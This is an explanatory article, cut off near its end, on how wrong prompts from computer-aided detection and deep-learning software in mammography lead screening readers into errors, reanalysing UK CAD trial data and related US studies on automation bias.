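# Reader errors caused by incorrect computer prompts in mammography, from computer-aided detection to deep learning

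## What are computer prompts in mammography, and how can they be wrong?

Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast. Doctors use it to investigate lumps and other symptoms, and health services use it far more often to screen women without symptoms at regular intervals, in the hope of finding any cancer while it is still small. Since 1998, software has helped the people who read these images by marking suspicious areas, and newer software also rates how suspicious they are. A prompt is any output of this kind, including a mark on a region, a score or a suggested category.

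Prompts are sometimes wrong. A wrong prompt can waste a few seconds of the reader's time, and it can cause the reader to make a mistake they would not have made alone.

### What a screening reader does

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a first screen between the ages of 50 and 53, and then every three years until they turn 71. A mammographer usually takes two X-rays of each breast, one from above and one from the side, so a case normally has four images. The person who interprets them is called the reader. UK readers include radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images), breast clinicians, and radiographers with extra training.

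The reader decides whether to recall each woman for further tests or send her back to routine screening. According to *Your guide to NHS breast screening* (2025), about 4 in every 100 screened women need further tests, and 1 of those 4 has cancer, so readers mostly look at normal breasts. *Breast screening*, the NHS guidance on image reading (2024), requires each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year, 4,000 of them from screening. At NHS detection rates, a reader working at that minimum sees a detectable cancer in screening about once every week and a half.

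The same guidance requires double reading, in which two readers report every case and a third reader or a small panel settles any disagreement, a step called arbitration. In the United States, a single radiologist typically reads each screening mammogram. In Britain, a second reader may catch an error that a prompt caused in the first, but this protection is weaker if both readers see the same prompt.

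Interval cancers are cancers that surface between two screening rounds, after a screen that readers judged normal. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020) reports that in England, of every 1,000 women screened, 8 are diagnosed with cancer and about 3 more develop an interval cancer within the next three years. Roughly four in five interval cancers left no sign on the earlier mammogram. The rest left signs, usually changes that are hard to see except with hindsight.

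A reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader does not recall. Sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers count as missed. In the NHS figures, it is 8 out of 11, or 73%, if every interval cancer counts, but 8 out of 8.6, or 93%, if only the fifth that were already on the images count. For software, sensitivity is the share of cancers that it marks in the right place, and specificity is the share of normal cases on which it places no mark.

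American radiologists record their opinion on a scale called BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Its main categories are 1 (negative), 2 (benign), 3 (probably benign), 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suggestive of malignancy). Category 0 means that the case needs more images, which in screening amounts to a recall. Other countries have their own scales. Norwegian readers also score each breast from 1 to 5, but their 2 means "probably benign" and is enough to send the case to a consensus meeting (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*), whereas a BI-RADS 2 is not.

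### Two generations of software

Readers sometimes miss a cancer because their eyes never settle on the abnormality, and sometimes because they notice it and dismiss it. The older software, computer-aided detection (CAD), was meant to prevent only the first kind of error. The best-known product was the R2 ImageChecker M1000, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in June 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998), the device marks regions of interest for the radiologist to consider after the initial reading. The reader still decided whether a marked spot warranted a recall. The labelling also warned users not to dismiss their own findings just because the device had not marked them.

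*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) describes what a reader saw with a later version. A screen displayed a small, low-resolution copy of the mammogram marked with symbols: an asterisk for a possible mass, a solid triangle for possible microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium that can accompany early cancer), and a four-pointed star where the software detected both. A bigger symbol meant a higher computed likelihood of malignancy. The reader then looked again at the marked places on the films and added anything they had missed.

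The manufacturer's product had a reputation for catching nearly all cancers, but also for many false alarms. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites earlier evaluations that found a sensitivity of around 90% and an average of 2.06 prompts per case. At that rate, screening 1,000 women produces about 2,000 prompts, while readers detect about 8 cancers. Readers therefore rejected most prompts. In a study by Freer and Ulissey, summarised in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009), radiologists rejected 97.4% of the prompts.

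The 90% also depends on which cancers go into the test. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), researchers ran CAD on the earlier, supposedly normal mammograms of 31 women with interval cancers. It marked the cancer in 16 of them, while placing 2.8 marks per case. Of the 11 cancers classed as plain misses by the original readers, it marked 10. CAD was much better at marking cancers that a careful second look would have found than at marking faint signs.

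Newer systems use deep learning. Their developers train a neural network on large numbers of mammograms with known outcomes, and the network learns from them which image features go with cancer. These systems tend to place fewer marks than older ones. In *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*, Mayo, Kent and colleagues (2019) ran a later version of ImageChecker and a prototype deep-learning system on the same 245 mammograms. Of the 242 cases without cancer, ImageChecker left 17% unmarked and the deep-learning system left 48% unmarked. Both systems marked all three cancers, but three is too few to compare their sensitivity.

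The bigger change for readers is that newer systems give their findings numerical scores. Transpara, a widely studied commercial product, gives each suspicious region a score of up to 100. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* explains that it then converts the highest region score from all four images into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. Some versions show a verbal category instead. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) describe the version used at their American hospital, which labels scores up to 42 "low", 43 to 74 "intermediate" and 75 or above "elevated". It marks soft-tissue findings with a circle and calcifications with a diamond, marks at most two findings per image, and shows no marks when the score is low. *Retrospective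 evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025) describes another product, ProFound AI, which gives the examination a single case score from 0 to 100.

A CAD mark prompted the reader to look at a particular place on the mammogram. Newer systems can also be wrong about how likely cancer is, because they give a score, such as 90, or label the whole examination "low", meaning that cancer is unlikely.

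### Kinds of wrong output

Software can fail to mark a cancer that is visible on a mammogram. Moshina and colleagues retrospectively ran Transpara on Norwegian screening mammograms from 46 cases of interval cancer. Three radiologists who knew where each cancer had later been found judged that 8 of the 46 had been obvious on the original images. Transpara correctly marked 5 of those 8, but not the other 3.

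One of the other 3 cancers was unmarked and received a low score that would have looked reassuring to the reader.

In the remaining 2, the software marked something other than the cancer. One was the examination of a 57-year-old woman screened in 2018, who had a mass in the upper outer part of her left breast. The software placed its mark elsewhere, with a region score of 43, the lowest that produces a mark, and gave the examination an 8 out of 10. A year later, doctors diagnosed an 18 mm invasive cancer where the mass had been. An incorrectly marked cancer like this is easy to miss in the statistics, because an examination score of 8 looks like a success. Ambinder and colleagues found that, among women with no breast surgery or biopsy clip, 92% of cancers were in examinations that the software rated intermediate or elevated, but it marked only 87% of the cancers themselves.

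Interval cancers are imperfect evidence of computer error. Ambinder and colleagues found that the software had given a low rating or marked the wrong place in 15 of 18 interval cancers. But half of the 18 were found by magnetic resonance imaging, a more sensitive test for women at high risk, so some may not have been visible on the mammogram.

A false-positive prompt marks a spot where there is no cancer. Mayo and colleagues describe a woman whose mammogram had a CAD triangle on a small group of calcifications. Her radiologist recalled her, and a needle biopsy found sclerosing adenosis, a benign condition. The newer software did not mark the spot. We can't tell from such a case whether the triangle caused the recall, since the radiologist may well have worried about the calcifications anyway. Mayo and colleagues say only that the biopsy could have been avoided if the mark caused the recall.

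Finally, a prompt can mark the right place but give it the wrong grade. For example, a system might find a cancerous mass and suggest BI-RADS 2, benign. Grades can also be wrong for a whole group of patients. Transpara's vendor expects cancer in 16.7% of examinations rated "elevated". Ambinder and colleagues found it in 13.6% of these examinations among women with no surgery or clip, and in 5.5% among women with earlier breast surgery. The 5.5% figure is based on only 9 cancers, but it suggests that the label overstated the likelihood of cancer about threefold for women with earlier surgery.

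Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that readers make in response to incorrect prompts. In a 1998 flight simulator study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues separated errors of omission from errors of commission, and *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, applies these terms to mammography. An error of omission is a failure to recall a woman because the software did not prompt her cancer, while an error of commission is a recall for a harmless feature that the software wrongly prompted. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own observation.

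With CAD, a missing mark could lead to an error of omission and a false mark to an error of commission. Ratings make this distinction less clear. A reader who accepts a "benign" rating for a cancer misses the cancer, which resembles omission, but does so by believing incorrect information from the software, which is how commission works. Here, an error of omission means missing what the software missed, and an error of commission means accepting what it wrongly indicated, whatever the consequence for the woman.

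### How researchers measure the effect

Wrong prompts on cancers are rare in practice because cancers are rare. If 8 in every 1,000 women have cancer and the software misses one cancer in ten, a researcher would need about 25,000 mammograms to collect 20 missed cancers. Each reader in the experiment would have to read every mammogram, which would take five years at the NHS minimum reading volume.

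So experimenters use enriched test sets, with far more cancers or computer errors than a reader would meet in a clinic. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), half of the 150 examinations contained cancer. Adding cancers may still not produce enough computer errors. The British trial of CAD that Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed had 60 cancers among 180 cases, but CAD had missed only about 16 of them, so the team put together a new set with more cancers that CAD had missed.

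An enriched set can show how often readers err when the computer errs. It cannot show how much harm this does in a screening programme, which also depends on how rare the computer's errors are:

extra cancers missed = cancers present × share the software misses × rise in the reader's miss rate on those cancers

If wrong prompts raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would cause 8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16 extra missed cancers per 1,000 women, or about one per 6,000 women, before counting any cancers that correct prompts helped to find. Artificial sets may also change how people read, because readers who have just seen many cancers expect more. Gilbert and colleagues therefore trained their readers on sets in which the share of cancers fell step by step from 25% to 5%, so that they would get used to dismissing prompts.

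The other requirement is a comparison with unaided reading, meaning the same cases read without computer output. Gilbert and colleagues found that readers recalled 82% of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly and 15% of those it had not. But large, bright, ragged masses are easier for both software and people to detect than faint ones, so a gap of this kind would appear even if every reader had ignored the prompts.

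To tell whether a misleading prompt or a hard case caused an error, researchers need to know how readers do without the computer. The same readers can go through the cases twice, with and without it, which avoids differences in skill, but they may remember some images. The British trial kept the two sessions at least a week apart. Or a second group can do the unaided reading, which avoids the memory problem, but the groups may differ in ability. Alberdi and colleagues had planned only to record what readers did when CAD was wrong. When the readers missed far more cancers than expected, the researchers could not tell whether the computer or the difficulty of the cases was the cause, so they asked 19 other readers to look at the same mammograms without CAD.

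## Did UK readers miss more cancers when CAD missed them?

Between January 2001 and July 2002, 50 readers at five English screening centres took part in a trial of the R2 ImageChecker. The Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, which commissions research for the NHS, funded the trial. The organisers wanted to know whether a radiographer with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader of each case.

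In the study described in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005), 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians each read 180 cases twice, once with CAD and once without, in random order. Of the 60 cancers, 40 had been found at screening and 20 were interval cancers that the original readers had missed. In the sessions with CAD, readers had the films on a light box and the prompts on a paper printout, and were told to look at the films first.

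On average, CAD made no measurable difference. Taylor and colleagues estimated sensitivity at 76% to 80% both with and without CAD. Specificity was 81% to 86% without CAD and 81% to 87% with it. These ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for the slightly different averages that another sample of readers would have given.

The team then repeated the study with 120 cases chosen to favour the software. Each of the 44 cancers in this set had previously been missed by a reader, and the team gave preference to cancers that CAD had marked. The 35 readers' sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% with CAD, but the confidence interval for the gain ran from slightly below zero to 6.4 percentage points, so the gain could have been due to chance. Taylor and colleagues also calculated that CAD would raise the cost of screening, and they did not recommend it for the NHS programme.

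### The trial, split by whether CAD was right

An average over 60 cancers could obscure how readers did on the ones CAD missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, a group of software reliability specialists and a psychologist at City University in London, obtained the raw data. Their 2005 paper, *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, reports readers' errors separately for about 45 cancers that CAD had marked correctly and about 15 that it had not.

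Without CAD, readers missed 14.0% of the cancers that the software marked correctly and 57.1% of those it did not. They saw no prompts in these sessions, so the difference came only from how hard the cancers were to detect. CAD tended to miss the same cancers as people did, which limited how much it could help.

With CAD, readers missed 12.4% of the cancers it marked correctly and 59.4% of those it missed. Compared with reading without CAD, the first rate was slightly lower and the second slightly higher, as one would expect if prompts influenced readers, but neither difference is statistically significant. The increase in misses on cancers that CAD missed amounts to 18 in about 750 decisions.

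Alberdi and colleagues found some evidence of an effect when they looked only at the decisions that changed. Readers reversed their decision on about one cancer in seven between the two sessions, which shows how much a reader's opinion of the same images varies anyway. On cancers that CAD missed, 89 decisions were worse with CAD and 73 were better. On correctly marked cancers, 113 were worse and 147 were better. Chance would produce a difference that large between the two groups of cancers about 3 times in 100. The correctness of the prompts therefore probably mattered, but the trial had too few CAD errors to show how much.

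CAD could have helped readers much more than it did. In the sessions without CAD, readers missed a cancer 741 times, and in 314 of those the software had marked the right place. If readers had recalled every correctly marked cancer without missing any they had found unaided, average sensitivity would have risen by about 10 percentage points. With the prompts, they still missed correctly marked cancers 279 times.

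### Study 1: a test set full of CAD errors

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues ran two experiments after the trial and reported them in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004).

In Study 1, 20 readers who had already taken part in the trial read 60 new cases, all of them with CAD. Half of the cases were cancers. The software had marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, placed marks only in the wrong places on 11, and placed no marks at all on 9. It was therefore wrong on 20 of the 30. (The paper's abstract gives the proportion as 50%, but its text and table both give 20 of 30.)

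The researchers wanted the readers to behave as they had in the trial, so they made the new set resemble the trial's three sets. Like each of those, it had 60 cases, with only slightly more cancers than the trial set with the most and nearly as many correctly marked cancers as any of them. The cases came from the manufacturer's collection, and the researchers checked that the same version of the software had processed them. They did not warn the readers that CAD would miss far more cancers than before.

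Cancers made up a larger share of the unmarked cases in the new set than in the trial, and this difference could not be hidden. A set in the trial contained one or two unmarked cancers and between 6 and 11 unmarked normal cases, while the new set contained 9 unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked normal cases. An unmarked case was therefore normal about four times out of five or more in the trial, but only two times out of three in the new set. A reader who had learned to find a blank printout reassuring would do worse on the new set.

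The results surprised the researchers. Average sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% for readers with CAD in the trial, and individual readers ranged from 27% to 70%. Readers did worst on the unmarked cancers. Seven of the nine were each dismissed by at least 18 of the 20 readers, including two that nobody recalled, though 16 readers recalled one of the others.

### Study 2: the same cases without CAD

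In Study 2, 19 readers who had not taken part in Study 1 looked at the same 60 cases without CAD, for comparison. Eleven of them had taken part in the trial.

The unaided readers recalled 68% of the cancers, with individuals ranging from 50% to 87%. That is below the sensitivity of around 80% that Alberdi and colleagues regard as usual in practice, so the cancers were indeed difficult, but it is well above 52%.

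| Type of cancer | Number of cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| Incorrectly marked | 11 | 53% | 66% | 13 points |
| Unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% | 25 points |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% | 16 points |

The averages follow from the three types, weighted by the number of cancers in each:

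with CAD: (10 × 81% + 11 × 53% + 9 × 21%) ÷ 30 = 52.7%

without CAD: (10 × 90% + 11 × 66% + 9 × 46%) ÷ 30 = 68.0%

The mismatch between 52.7% and the published 52% comes from rounding in the percentages. The average reader with CAD recalled 4.6 fewer of the 30 cancers than the average reader without it, and about half of that shortfall came from the 9 unmarked cancers. The differences were statistically significant for the unmarked and incorrectly marked cancers but not for the correctly marked ones.

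Readers using CAD had a detection rate 60 percentage points higher for cancers that CAD marked correctly than for cancers it missed. The gap was still 44 points among readers without CAD, who never saw the marks, so most of it came from the cancers CAD missed being harder to detect.

*Automation bias in medical decision making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), a conference abstract about the same two studies, reports that readers recalled 46% of unprompted cancers with CAD and 88% without, a larger effect than in the full paper. This looks like a copying error. In the full paper, both figures describe the readers without CAD, who recalled 46% of the unprompted cancers and correctly dismissed 88% of the unprompted normal cases. The right comparison is 21% with CAD and 46% without.

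### Cancers that may have been invisible

A cancer that no one can see on a mammogram cannot be used to test whether prompts mislead readers. To identify such cancers, Alberdi and colleagues asked six of the most experienced readers from Study 2 to look at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was.

For seven of the cancers, at least half of these judges thought that few or no readers would recall the woman. At least two judges described one of the seven as visible but difficult, and the researchers treated the other six as probably invisible on mammography. Five of the six were mainly calcifications. CAD left four of the six unmarked and marked the other two in the wrong place.

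Without these six, sensitivity was 61% for readers with CAD and 73% for readers without it, a difference that was still statistically significant. Sensitivity was 33% with CAD and 54% without it on the unmarked cancers, and 55% and 67% on the incorrectly marked ones.

So the effect did not depend on invisible cancers. But the recheck leaves only five unmarked cancers, too few to learn much about unmarked cancers in general, however many readers look at them.

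It's also not clear that the six cancers were invisible. They included both cancers that no reader with CAD recalled, yet 6 of the 19 unaided readers recalled one of these and 4 recalled the other. The published percentages imply that unaided readers recalled the four excluded unmarked cancers about 36% of the time, three times as often as they recalled unmarked normal cases. Some of them may have seen something, or they may have recalled these women because of some other feature in a dense, difficult breast. The statistics would count such a recall as a success even though the reader had not found the cancer.

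### What the readers noticed

After Study 1, the researchers used a questionnaire to ask its 20 readers how the new cases compared with those in the trial. Only 10 replied, so their answers are weak evidence.

CAD had missed about two-thirds of the cancers, up from roughly a quarter, but four of the 10 readers thought the proportion was the same as before. Eight thought the new cases were as easy as the old ones or easier. Five said the prompts had been more useful this time because there were fewer distracting ones. There were fewer prompts partly because the software had failed to mark so many cancers.

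These readers were experienced, and they had just read a set in which CAD was wrong on most of the cancers. If several of them didn't notice, readers in a clinic would find it even harder to notice, because they rarely learn straight away whether a case was cancer. However, the researchers had taken steps to keep the study's readers from noticing.

### Were the two groups of readers comparable?

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that different people read the mammograms with and without CAD. The researchers had not planned Study 2 in advance, so they did not randomly assign readers to the two studies.

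Study 1 had 12 radiologists, 7 radiographers and 1 breast clinician, and Study 2 had 6 radiologists, 7 radiographers and 6 breast clinicians. This difference in professions is unlikely to explain why the readers with CAD did worse, because they included twice as many radiologists, and in the trial Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity between radiologists and radiographers.

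A difference in strictness between the groups is more worrying. Some readers recall anything slightly doubtful, while others recall only what looks clearly suspicious. The readers with CAD recalled fewer cancers but also fewer normal cases (10% against 14%). The difference in normal cases was not quite statistically significant, but it matters because a stricter group would miss more cancers with or without CAD.

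The odds of recall, meaning the share of cases recalled divided by the share not recalled, are one way to compare readers with and without CAD. The last column of the next table shows how many times higher these odds were for readers without CAD. The calculation uses the published percentages and leaves out the six cancers that were probably invisible.

| Type of case | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Ratio of odds |
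|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with false marks | 8% | 13% | 1.7 |
| Normal, unmarked | 6% | 12% | 2.1 |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% | 2.1 |
| Cancer, incorrectly marked | 55% | 67% | 1.7 |
| Cancer, unmarked | 33% | 54% | 2.4 |

The unaided readers had roughly twice the odds of recalling a case of any kind, including cancers that CAD had marked correctly and normal cases that it had marked by mistake. A correct mark on a cancer seems unlikely to discourage recall, so the simplest explanation is that the readers in Study 1 were stricter about recall to begin with.

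The trial gives little support to another possibility, that CAD makes readers less willing to recall cases in general. The same readers recalled correctly marked cancers slightly more often with CAD than without it, and they recalled normal cases with false marks about equally often (20.0% with CAD and 18.9% without). Among normal cases, their recall rate fell only for the unmarked ones, from 15.5% without CAD to 9.7% with it. This drop in false recalls is a benefit, and it suggests that readers did take a blank printout as reassurance.

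If strictness alone halved the odds of recall, it would have lowered recall of the nine unmarked cancers from 46% to about 30%, but the actual figure was 21%. By this estimate, CAD accounts for roughly 9 of the 25 points between 46% and 21%, and for very little of the difference on incorrectly marked cancers. The estimate is crude because it uses percentages averaged over easy and hard cases, and CAD's true share could be larger. Still, 25 points is better read as the top of the plausible range for CAD's effect than as the best estimate.

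The other common objection is that the test set was enriched. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this can't by itself explain the difference between the studies, since both groups read the same cases. But it limits how far the results apply to screening. The readers were relying on a reputation CAD had earned elsewhere, and the researchers had deliberately built a test set where it didn't hold. In a clinic, an unmarked case is almost always normal, so readers would nearly always be right to take reassurance from the absence of marks.

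### The same readers, feature by feature

Every reader in the trial read every case with and without CAD, so the comparison did not depend on two different groups of readers. Its weakness was that it used recall decisions, which are an imprecise measure of whether a reader found the cancer. A reader might recall a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot in the other breast, and the trial would count the cancer as found.

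The readers had, however, drawn the position of everything they noticed on a paper form and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 5. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to these forms. An expert radiologist identified where the cancers were, and the researchers traced those areas and the CAD prompts onto a transparent sheet. They laid the sheet over each reader's form to see which areas the reader had marked. They did this for 2,889 forms covering 59 of the 60 cancers, because the paperwork for the other cancer was missing.

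All 50 readers had recalled 14 of the cancers in both sessions, so the analysis concentrated on the other 45. In about 13.5% of the recalls of these 45 cancers, the reader had not identified the cancer as the most suspicious area. This happened 196 times with CAD and 196 times without it. The exact percentage depends on how one decides that a reader has found a cancer, and the researchers advise caution about it. But these recalls mean that the sensitivity figures in these studies somewhat overstate how well readers found cancers. They also make it more plausible that some unaided readers in Study 2 recalled an "invisible" cancer for the wrong reason.

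The 45 cancers had 82 separate features that pointed to malignancy. CAD correctly prompted 48 of these, missed 33 and labelled one as the wrong kind of abnormality. The researchers compared how often readers marked each feature, and how often they rated it 3 or higher, with and without the prompts.

| Cancer features | Change with CAD in how often readers marked them | Change with CAD in how often readers rated them suspicious |
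|---|---|---|
| Correctly prompted (48) | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Not correctly prompted (34) | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| All (82) | −1.0 points | −0.4 points |

The changes in the first two rows were statistically significant, but the overall changes were not. A missing prompt did more harm per feature than a correct prompt did good, but there were more correct prompts, so the effects almost cancelled out. These effects are direct evidence that readers had not simply ignored CAD, which would have been an easy explanation for the trial's flat average. A 2013 reanalysis by Povyakalo et al. examined where CAD had helped and where it had hindered in the trial.

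False prompts also affected readers. In the 45 cancer cases, readers were 12.3 percentage points more likely to mark a harmless area if CAD had prompted it, and 4.9 percentage points more likely to rate it suspicious. Some of this is expected, because CAD is meant to make readers check more places, and readers who do so will report more of them. The number of recalls made for the wrong reason did not increase. However, the analysis did not include women without cancer, whom false prompts would harm most.

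These results are much better controlled than the comparison between Study 1 and Study 2, and they show a much smaller effect. Readers with CAD were 3.7 points less likely to rate an unprompted cancer feature as suspicious, while they were 25 points less likely to recall an unmarked cancer in the follow-up studies. Part of the difference is probably due to strictness. Another part may be real, because only 3 to 6 of the 60 cancers in the trial had no marks at all, and most of CAD's misses had marks elsewhere on the images. If it takes a completely blank printout to reassure readers, the trial included very few cases that could show this.

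The feature-level analysis also has weaknesses. It depends on one expert's opinion of where the cancers were and excludes the 14 easiest cancers. The readers were also new to CAD. Alberdi and colleagues call the results preliminary for these reasons. Longer experience could have made readers better at discounting CAD's errors or more reliant on CAD.

### American experiments

Researchers in the United States found similar effects with other readers and, in one case, with a design that controlled the software's accuracy directly.

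Taplin and his colleagues tested CAD on 341 mammograms selected from more than 56,000 screening mammograms taken between 1996 and 1998. Patient Care Online reported that radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests for a visible abnormality that the software had not marked than when they read without the software. Taplin thought they might have trusted the software's interpretation over their own.

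Zheng et al. (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, varied the quality of the prompts while keeping the readers and images the same. Seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammograms on a screen under five conditions. One had no prompts. In the other four, the software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and placed either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The images contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications.

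With the most accurate prompts (90% of abnormalities marked and 0.5 false marks per image), the radiologists did significantly better than without prompts. As the prompts became less accurate, so did all seven radiologists. They also missed significantly more abnormalities that the software had not marked. False marks affected their detection of masses more than missing marks did, and the reverse was true for microcalcifications.

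In Zheng et al., the same radiologists read the same images under every condition, so a stricter group of readers or a harder set of cancers cannot explain the results. The study is therefore a useful check on the British follow-up studies, although it had only seven radiologists and about 70% of its cases contained an abnormality.

The best condition was also close to the ImageChecker's reputed performance, since about two prompts per case, over four images, is roughly 0.5 per image. In the British trial, the software marked only about three-quarters of the cancers, many of which were chosen to be difficult. Readers there may have gained little from CAD partly because it was considerably less accurate on those cancers than the version that helped the American radiologists.

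## How could CAD harm some decisions when the average did not change?

In the British trial, correct prompts helped readers slightly and missing prompts hindered them slightly, so the average barely changed. The trial could also show no overall change if CAD helped some readers and hindered others, even though it was systematically affecting individual decisions.

The trial's original analysis found no evidence that CAD affected more and less able readers differently. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reached a different conclusion from the same data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. They suspected that CAD's effect depended on both how hard a cancer was to detect and how good the reader was, so they estimated the effect for each combination.

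### Scoring the cancers and the readers

In this analysis, a cancer's difficulty is the share of readers who missed it when they read without CAD. A cancer that 10 of the 50 readers missed has a difficulty of 0.2. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because every reader recalled them without CAD. The average difficulty was 0.24.

The score for readers is called discriminating ability, and it also comes from the sessions without CAD:

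discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls 80% of the cancers and correctly dismisses 80% of the normal cases has a discriminating ability of 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A reader who made no mistakes would score 1. Sensitivity alone would be a poor measure of skill, because a reader who recalled every woman would have perfect sensitivity but a discriminating ability of 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

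### Estimating CAD's effect

The data contain two yes-or-no decisions for each reader and cancer, one made without CAD and one made with it. To get probabilities from these decisions, the researchers used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome from one or more numbers. They fitted one regression to the decisions made without CAD and another to the decisions made with it. Each regression used the cancer's difficulty and the reader's ability to estimate the chance that a reader of that ability would recall a cancer of that difficulty.

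The researchers built both regressions with a stepwise procedure that started with a constant and added terms, such as powers of difficulty or products of difficulty and ability, only where a term improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Both regressions ended up with terms that combined difficulty and ability, so the estimated effect of a cancer's difficulty depended on the reader's ability.

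CAD's impact is the difference between the two estimates:

impact = probability of recall with CAD − probability of recall without CAD

A positive impact means that CAD made the right decision more likely. The largest gain was for a reader with an ability of 0.51 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.28, where the estimated chance of recall rose from 66.3% to 75.0%, an impact of +0.087. The largest loss was for a reader with an ability of 0.758 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.50, where the estimated chance of recall fell from 73.5% to 51.0%, an impact of −0.225.

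### What the reanalysis found

Povyakalo and colleagues plotted the impact of CAD for all combinations of reader ability and cancer difficulty, and used the plot to group the readers and cancers. They separated the 6 readers with an ability of at least 0.65 from the other 44. They classed the 15 cancers that at least half of the unaided readers had missed as difficult and the other 45 as easy, though each group covered a wide range of difficulty. They then used the readers' actual decisions to compare sensitivity with and without CAD.

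| Readers | Cancers | Decisions in each session | Recalled without CAD | Change with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | 45 easier | 1,980 | 89.8% | +1.6 points |
| 44 less discriminating | 15 harder | 660 | 29.3% | not significant |
| 6 most discriminating | 45 easier | 270 | 92.2% | not significant |
| 6 most discriminating | 15 harder | 90 | 40.4% | −14.5 points |

The 95% confidence interval is 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points for the gain and 3.4 to 25.7 points for the loss.

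The loss looks much bigger than the gain, but it applies to far fewer decisions:

decisions gained: 44 readers × 45 cancers × 0.016 ≈ 32

decisions lost: 6 readers × 15 cancers × 0.145 ≈ 13

The net gain is 19 out of 3,000 decisions, or 0.6 percentage points of sensitivity. This leaves out the other two groups in the table, which seem to have had almost no net effect. For the whole trial, the earlier analysis by Alberdi and colleagues found that 220 decisions about cancers were better with CAD and 202 were worse, a net gain of 18.

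Povyakalo and colleagues conclude that the trial's average did not change because positive and negative effects cancelled out. The arithmetic only partly supports this. Without the 13 lost decisions, CAD would have raised average sensitivity by about 1.1 points, which would probably still have been too small for the trial to detect. The average stayed flat mainly because the gain on the easier cancers was so small. Readers already recalled nine in ten of these without CAD.

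The average also depends on which cancers and readers a trial includes, as Alberdi and colleagues stress in their handbook chapter. If the same 50 readers had read 30 easier and 30 harder cancers, with the same effects per decision, they would have gained about 21 decisions and lost about 26, and CAD would have looked slightly harmful. A trial with no harder cancers would have found only a benefit. A screening programme can't assume that a trial's average applies to it unless its cancers and readers are similar to the trial's.

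### CAD failed on the cancers that readers missed

CAD marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers (82%) but only 4 of the 15 harder ones (27%). Unaided readers missed cancers 741 times, and 519 of those misses were on the 15 harder ones, so CAD was less accurate on the cancers where readers most needed help.

These figures imply that CAD marked 41 cancers, but another table in the same paper gives 45, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even if all four extra cancers were in the harder group, CAD would have marked only 8 of those 15, or 53%.

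The handbook chapter calls the degree to which software and readers make different errors their "diversity", and argues that it matters more than the software's average accuracy. In the trial, CAD marked 45 of 60 cancers, a sensitivity of 75%. If its 15 misses had all been among the 18 cancers that every reader recalled unaided, it would have marked the cancer in all 741 of the readers' misses. If it had missed the 15 harder cancers instead, it would have marked the cancer in only 222 of them. If its errors had been unrelated to the readers' errors, it would have done so in about 556 (75% of 741). It actually marked the cancer in 314.

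Software has also done poorly in other studies on the cases that people find hard, including the faint interval cancers in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*. Newer software can have the same problem. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, a deep-learning system for chest X-rays detected 42 of 45 distinct lesions but only 10 of 20 subtle ones. When the system marked a lesion that readers had missed, they accepted the mark for 74% of the distinct lesions but only 55% of the subtle ones.

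CAD does not always make readers worse at detecting hard cancers. The 19 radiologists in the interval-cancer study recalled only 32% of the cancers without CAD, about the same share as the British readers recalled of their 15 harder cancers. With CAD, the radiologists recalled 42%, and 17 of the 19 improved. CAD had marked about half of these cancers, so it could help more often than on the harder cancers in the British trial. Part of the improvement may reflect a greater willingness to recall anyone, because the radiologists' recall rate for women without cancer also rose, from 17% to 24%.

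### Did the best readers really lose?

The weakest part of the reanalysis is the loss among the six most discriminating readers. It comes from only 90 pairs of decisions and amounts to about two cancers per reader.

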